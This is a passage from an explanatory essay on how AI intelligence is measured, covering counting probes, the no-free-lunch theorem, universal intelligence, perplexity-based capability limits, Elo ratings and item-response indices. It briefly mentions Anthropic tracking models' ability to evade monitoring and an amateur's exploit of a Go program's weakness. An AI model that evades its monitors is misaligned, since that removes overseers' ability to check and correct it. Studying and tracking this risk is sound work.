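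Later reasoning models have largely mastered the rare shifts. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, report that OpenAI's o3-mini correctly decoded 98.4% of words across all 25 shifts when it had plenty of time to reason. They tested only words common in online text, so their result doesn't show whether unlikely answers still cause errors. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small models random strings of letters and examined which shift they treated as most likely. Each model clearly favored some shifts, although none was a better answer than any other.

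Even the best models still have trouble counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between. Each model was nearly always right up to a certain length and nearly always wrong soon after. The limit was 50 items for the median model, 317 for Claude Fable 5, and 627 for the best model. Wrong answers were often round numbers. McCoy and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 was most accurate at multiples of ten.

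A person with a pencil can count as far as patience allows. In the median case, step-by-step reasoning made no difference to the models' counting, although it used 224 times as much text. This is probably because a note such as "that makes 40" is useless if the model can't find its place again among identical items. Few examiners would think to vary the punctuation between items, but one leading model could count to 89 when commas separated them and only to 19 when section signs (§) did.

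Dai and Fan also examined the internal processing of six models and could read the count much more accurately from the early stages than from the last ones. So the models have some of the competence, in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, but it doesn't reach the answer. Letting a program do the counting may also fail if the model has to copy out the row for the program, because the two models that Dai and Fan tested on copying began to make errors after a few hundred items.

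### Why keep people as the standard?

Tests built around people can mislead in both directions, but testing machines on everything instead doesn't work, because of the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a coin has landed heads twice and someone has to predict the third flip. Two of the eight possible sequences of three flips start with two heads. One ends in heads and the other in tails, so either prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true after any other pair of flips. Averaged over all eight sequences, every rule for predicting the third flip, clever or stupid, is right exactly half the time.

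David Wolpert and William Macready proved a much more general version for search methods in 1997, showing that a method that does better on some problems must do worse on the rest. A genius, a mouse and random guessing would all get the same score on a test that weighted every possible problem equally.

François Chollet builds on this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that nothing can be good at every possible task, so an intelligence can be general only over some range of tasks, which a tester has to specify. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over that range, given its initial knowledge and the amount of experience it had. Skill alone is a poor measure, because a developer can produce it through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. AlphaGo's skill at Go, for example, is little evidence of how quickly it could learn another game.

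People, too, are general only over a limited range. Most people can look at a page of dots and draw a round trip through all of them that is close to the shortest possible. But they are worse at finding the longest trip than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot. Chollet uses this example to show that human minds suit some problems much better than others, even when the problems look alike. He still concludes that researchers "should benchmark progress specifically against human intelligence". The human range is the one we understand, it contains the tasks we care about, and people are the only working example we have of such broad ability.

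This is a good defence of choosing human tasks, but it gives no reason to assume that a model with a high score has the other abilities a person with that score would have. Chollet's own definition counts against that assumption, because a model that has read most of the internet starts an exam with far more preparation than any student.

Tests can also use ranges other than the human one. Buckner mentions the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest that tests programs on dozens of tasks from research on animals. People choose those tasks too, but at least not for being hard for people. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research on machines has to begin with human abilities, since those are the ones we know, but they say it should be free to end up with a list of abilities that fits machines better than it fits us.

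### Are people general at all?

Many researchers describe their goal as artificial general intelligence and measure it against people, which assumes that people are general. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they don't have the memory to explore enough sequences of moves.

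Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well at every possible task. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he calls brains "extremely general" because, like a general-purpose computer, they could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

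LeCun and three colleagues developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen is superb at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. They reply to Hassabis that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots.

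The sliver is tiny. Even with only ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for turning them into a yes-or-no answer, or about 10³⁰⁸. A patient person could write down any one of these rules as a table with 1,024 lines, which is roughly Hassabis's point. But the theorem is about prediction, and nobody who had seen the first hundred lines of a typical table could predict the rest. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so being unable to guess them isn't much of a weakness.

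Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory is not enough to show that human intelligence is general, because any laptop is general in that sense. His examples are more convincing. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle. Evolution did not prepare anyone to design airliners, and most people would call a range that includes airliners, chess and quantum theory general. The disagreement is then largely about how wide a range has to be to count as general.

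The two men agree on more than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis thought the systems of the time were "nowhere near" it. That was four months before OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem.

#### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) instead of general intelligence. A system with SAI could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They consider their definition close to Chollet's, but they refuse to call such a system general, and they reject his advice to measure progress against human intelligence. They point out that programs that improve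 by playing against themselves can surpass people without imitating them, so human performance may be the wrong target.

They also expect specialists to outperform generalists. They argue that a system with limited resources that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than one that does nothing else. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, supports this view. But they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, and the theorem doesn't show how much real tasks have in common. The OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem was general-purpose.

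Speed of learning is a better measure than a fixed list of skills in one respect, because developers can't prepare a system for tasks it has never seen. But SAI still depends on a human standard. Its definition requires a system to exceed humans at whatever humans can do, so testers still have to measure humans. Beyond the human range, it counts only useful tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open what "useful" means. A tester comparing two systems therefore still has to choose the tasks. If one system learns a new board game in an hour and a new language in a month, while another needs a week for each, the choice of tasks determines which one ranks as more intelligent.

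## Measures that do not depend on people

By the "no free lunch" theorem, a test that gives every possible problem the same weight can't distinguish high intelligence from low, so any useful measure has to favour some problems over others. Chollet would let people decide which ones, but researchers have also weighted problems by how simple they are, scored models on how well they predict text, and rated machines by their results against one another.

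### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published *Universal Intelligence* in 2007. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses each action from everything it has seen so far.
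- μ is an environment, a program that answers each action with something to observe and a reward. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer could run in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

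The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program, so simple environments count most. An environment with no pattern needs a very long program and gets almost no weight, which is how Legg and Hutter avoid the no-free-lunch theorem.

Suppose there are only three environments, each lasting 100 turns. On every turn the agent either presses a button or leaves it alone, and it earns 0.01 for the right choice. In the first environment it should always press. In the second it should press only on odd-numbered turns, and in the third only on turns whose number is prime. The program lengths in this table are invented:

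| Environment | Weight | Agent that always presses | Agent that presses on primes | Agent that learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press every turn (2 bits) | 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Press on odd turns (4 bits) | 1/16 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Press on primes (7 bits) | 1/128 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Universal intelligence | | 0.283 | 0.116 | 0.304 |

For the agent that always presses, the calculation is

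1/4 × 1.00 + 1/16 × 0.50 + 1/128 × 0.25 ≈ 0.283.

The agent that learns scores highest, despite making a few mistakes while it works out each pattern. But the agent that can only press a button scores nearly as high, because the simplest environment has more than three quarters of the total weight.

#### Why nobody can calculate it

No program can compute K(μ) for every environment. Being sure that a program is the shortest requires checking that no shorter program does the same thing. Some shorter programs will still be running however long one waits, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for telling which will ever finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

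Researchers can approximate the measure by sampling. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness generated random programs in a very small programming language, used them as environments, and averaged the rewards that each of several learning programs earned in them. In the same year Javier Insa-Cabrera, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a related test to people and to Q-learning, a simple method for learning from rewards. Q-learning did about as well as the people. It is clearly not as intelligent as a person, so either the sampled environments were too simple to use most of what people can do, or people do badly in unfamiliar environments.

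#### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, or in theoretical terms on the reference machine that runs it. One language might have a built-in command for prime numbers while another needs a page of code. A fixed translation program converts one language into the other, so the choice changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. In most of the theory of complexity this difference is harmless, but it matters here because each bit doubles or halves a weight. A 20-bit translation program could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

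Suppose the reference machine in the toy case has a short command for primes but none for pressing every time, so the first environment takes 7 bits and the third takes 2. The agent that always presses then scores 0.102 and the agent that presses on primes scores 0.298, which reverses their order. The agent that learns still comes first, with 0.304, because it does well in every environment.

A good learner can also score badly once all environments are allowed. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. On that machine, a very short program describes a world that rewards exactly what the agent would have done anyway. A learner that tries something else even once gets no reward in that world ever again. Hutter co-invented the measure,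 which he and Leike call "entirely subjective".

Choosing a reference machine requires human judgement, even if we insist on a "natural" one without odd commands for particular agents. There is no agreed definition of natural, and a language that seems natural to us is one that people designed for their own problems.

Universal intelligence has a true zero, the score of an agent that earns no reward in any environment. It would therefore make sense to say that one agent scores twice as high as another, provided the reference machine is fixed. It is the only one of these measures designed as a scale of intelligence in general, and it would show how far a machine is above people if anyone could calculate the scores of both.

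### How well a model predicts text

Loss is much easier to calculate. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its surprise at the token that actually comes next is the negative logarithm of that token's probability, and its loss is the average surprise over N tokens:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss is their average, 2 bits. Perplexity expresses this loss as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average surprise, here 2² = 4. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

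Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, showed that predicting and compressing are the same problem. A model with a loss of 2 bits per token on a text can be used to store that text in about 2 bits per token. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI developers as training a compressor on a very large amount of data, then using most of their other methods to "harness" the resulting intelligence.

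#### People against small models

People can do the same task as a language model by covering up part of a text and guessing what comes next. For a while, people seemed to be better at it. A 2020 presentation put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, where lower is better.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that the two figures came from different collections of text. Worse, nobody had measured the 12. It came from a 2017 study in which people rated how human some sentences looked. The researchers fitted a curve to the results of several weak models, then extended it far beyond the data to estimate the figure for human writing.

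Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 60 people worked through random passages from the web, guessing the single most likely next token at each point and then seeing the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did better than every person.

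Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they still got between 26% and 32% right. Part of the gap between people and models came from the tokens, since people don't naturally think in pieces of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap was considerably smaller.

The first experiment did not measure how sure people were, which loss takes into account. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment collected them indirectly. It showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small. They rated how likely each token was to be the real one, choosing from eleven options between 1% and 99%.

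Enough answers of this kind determine a probability. Suppose someone thinks that "cat" is half as likely as the real word "dog", that "fox" is a quarter as likely, and that nothing else is possible. Then the probability they give to "dog" must be

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) ≈ 57%.

Shlegeris and colleagues sampled the likelier alternatives, corrected for the sampling, and estimated human perplexity from 1,640 comparisons. Their estimate was higher than the perplexity of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. The exact figure is uncertain because some players found the scoring hard to understand. People are also bad at turning a feeling into a percentage, which raises their perplexity even if they have a good sense of the language. The first experiment avoids that problem and gave the same result.

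People can write a sensible page, but neither GPT-2 small nor GPT-Neo could. A writer needs only one reasonable way to continue a text, while a predictor has to give the right probability to every way a stranger might have continued it. Prediction therefore benefits from knowing which surnames are common, which phrases sports reporters overuse and how often people mistype a word, none of which makes writing more coherent. A model can make up for poor reasoning by being very good at thousands of small regularities like these.

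These experiments showed that a small model can predict text as well as a person without anything like a person's understanding. Before them, it was plausible that such understanding was necessary. Human performance marks a point on the scale of loss, but knowing that a machine has passed it helps very little in predicting when it will match people at anything else.

#### OpenAI's figures and a limit "relative to people"

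Pachocki's essay of 22 November 2026 included previously unpublished losses for OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Newer models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

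If these loss figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a loss of 0.76. At a loss of 0.69, it would be 50%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 takes a little over five months at the new rate and would have taken more than three years at the old one.

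Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they understand their models better and can monitor them. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be.

A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman offered perplexity as the "closest approximation of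 model IQ". They didn't say who would check that companies obey or what would happen if one didn't. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The measure does not fit the aim, because an IQ is a rank among people and a loss of 0.76 is not. People predicted web text worse than a small model from 2019 did. Nobody has published a human loss on OpenAI's code, but if someone measured it, GPT-3.5 might well turn out to be "superhuman" there too. If so, a limit set some distance beyond the human level would either forbid models that companies released years ago or allow an arbitrary margin.

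In practice, companies would have to choose a loss by looking at what models can do when they reach it. That depends on other tests, which compare models with people or with human purposes. Companies could run those tests only after a model had reached that loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

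Mowshowitz quotes another comment on why loss still has an advantage over the amount of computing as a basis for limits. Much recent progress has come from using computing more efficiently, which a limit on computing would miss. Loss reflects the part of that progress that improves prediction.

#### Kaplan's counterexamples

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

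Kaplan's evidence comes from setting loss beside an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test results into one score. Three of the company's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Four OpenAI models make the same point more sharply:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
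| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model, have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit on loss would have treated those two as equally capable. Mowshowitz notes a similar pattern in OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost level although they were released nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining.

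Kaplan also objects that developers could change the number by adjusting how they train or how they format the test, and that a cap on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example of the first problem. A model that never produces the letter Z could be excellent at everything else, but it assigns Z a probability of zero, so the first Z in a text makes its loss infinite.

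According to oaoage, Anthropic plans instead to track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, among other measures. The last two still depend on people, because people do the monitoring and a speedup has to be measured against the research people do without AI.

#### Whose text?

Even as a measure of prediction alone, loss depends on the text. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured it on their own code, so their figures can't be compared directly, although the rates at which they fall can be. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped to build a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code, from a Reddit forum on depression to programs in Java, because a low loss on one kind doesn't guarantee a low loss on another. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each kind. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related worry about OpenAI's figures,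 that recent models may do better on code partly because developers now train them on more of it.

Models also divide text into tokens differently. If two models can each store a file in 100 bits, but one divides it into 50 tokens and the other into 40 longer ones, their losses are 2 and 2.5 bits per token. They predict the file equally well, so a fair comparison has to correct for token length. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

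A lower loss doesn't always mean more right answers, either. Suppose there are ten questions with two possible answers each. One model gives the right answer a 55% chance every time, so its top choice is always right, and its average loss is 0.60 in natural logarithms. Another gives the right answer a 99% chance on nine questions and 45% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.09. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis of confidence and accuracy to show that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower perplexity. The paper also proves that if a compact model of the usual kind predicts some text accurately and confidently, there is another text that it gets wrong with a very low perplexity.

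Some ratios between losses make sense because loss has a true zero, which a model would reach by predicting every token correctly with complete certainty. If the tokens are comparable, the model at 0.76 could be used to compress OpenAI's code into 77% of the space that GPT-3.5 would need. No model can reach zero on real text, because writers make choices that nobody could foresee, and the lowest achievable loss is unknown. The ratio compares file sizes, so it doesn't mean that the newer model is 23% more intelligent, and it doesn't measure how far either model is from people.

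### Ratings from machines' own results

Chess programs show how to build a scale without any text or any human score. The Elo system needs only a record of who beat whom. Its formula for the expected score can be turned round to give the difference in rating between two players from the share of points, s, that one takes from the other:

d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

When a new version of AlphaGo won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the difference was

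400 × log₁₀(0.89 / 0.11) ≈ 363 points.

No person took part in those games. Rating differences add up, so the scale can extend past the point where people stop winning. If a third program beat the new version by the same margin, it would be 726 rating points above the old one and should score 98.5% against it. Playing those two directly is a poor way to measure the difference, because the stronger one might win all 100 games, and the formula would then divide by zero and give an infinite difference. This happened when AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. A chain of programs of intermediate strength avoids the problem.

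Elo ratings have no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so it is meaningless to call Stockfish, at 3,650, 27% better than Magnus Carlsen, at 2,882. The 768-point difference is meaningful, however, and corresponds to odds of about 83 to 1 in expected points. In chess, we can therefore measure how far a program is above humans, at least on paper, but only in terms of winning. To connect the human and computer rating lists properly, people would have to play the programs often enough to score some points.

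The system also assumes that one number describes each player against all opponents. Kellin Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against a leading Go program would put him

400 × log₁₀(14 / 1) ≈ 458 points

above it. The program could beat any professional who played normally, so by simple addition Pelrine, an amateur, should be far stronger than all of them. He had found a weakness that the professionals weren't using. A rating based only on programs playing one another would have missed it as well, if none of them knew the trick.

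Most useful work has no opponent and no rules that decide a winner. LMArena, a website that rates language models in a similar way, instead shows users two anonymous answers to their question and lets them vote, so the measure depends on people again. If both answers are better than the voter could have written, the vote may depend on style, and the difference in rating shows how much more often people prefer one model, not how much more it can do.

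### Capability indices

Epoch AI and Anthropic build their indices from test questions instead of opponents. A simple average of test results has two faults. Old tests become so easy that they no longer distinguish between new models, as happened with MMLU, and few models have results on all the same tests. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with both faults by estimating the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together.

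Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the version behind one of its indices, for mathematics. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. If a is zero, every model has an even chance and the question reveals nothing.

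The formula puts all the models and questions on one scale. For example, suppose that a is 1 throughout and that there are two sets of questions. On the easier set, an old model gets 50% and a newer one gets 88%, so the newer model must be 2 units above the old one. On the harder set, the newer model gets 27% and the newest gets 73%, so the newest must be 2 units above the newer one. If the old model is at 0, the newer model is at 2, the newest is at 4, the easier questions are at 0 and the harder ones are at 3.

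Neither set alone could have compared the oldest and newest models well. By the same formula, the newest would get 98% on the easier questions and the oldest about 5% on the harder ones, so a small error in either score would greatly change the result. The model in the middle links them. With real data, a computer tries many values for all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations at once and keeps those that best match the recorded answers.

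The mathematics is the same as Elo's, with questions in place of opponents. When a is 1, one unit of ability equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. The zero is again arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scale is based on two models even though its numbers resemble IQ scores. The leading models have gained about 16.6 points a year, which makes the 20-point gap between these two equal to a little over a year of progress.

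#### Which questions?

An index reflects only the tests that go into it, and people choose those tests. In April 2026 Epoch AI used four measures to check whether progress had sped up. Its general index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index all showed that it had, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, which Epoch AI built from a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no change in pace.

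WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on those conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. Still, a tester who cared mostly about problems like WeirdML's could have used the same mathematical method and concluded that nothing special had happened.

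An index can also show how much progress a limit on loss would miss. Ivanov took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, and fitted a line that predicts a reasoning model's score on Epoch AI's index from that loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in loss.

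By that estimate, capping loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The estimate expresses Kaplan's examples as a rate, but Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' own models, particularly if a cap led them to put more effort into everything else. His results were similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens Ord's worry about code, at least for these models.

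#### Where people would go on the index

A tester could give the same questions to people and place them on the same ability scale. A model's distance above a person would then mean better odds of success on the same question, just as a difference in Elo means better odds of winning.

The method gives each test-taker one ability for all questions, and a single scale fitted to machines doesn't fit people. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, three people averaged 96.1% on visual puzzles and GPT-5.5 got 10.6%. With a discrimination of 1, that puts people 5.3 units above the model, or more than 900 Elo points. But on GPQA Diamond's science questions, leading models score higher than the experts. If testers fitted both sets together, the estimate of human ability would fall between the levels for each set, so it wouldn't describe people accurately on either, and adding more puzzles would raise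 it.
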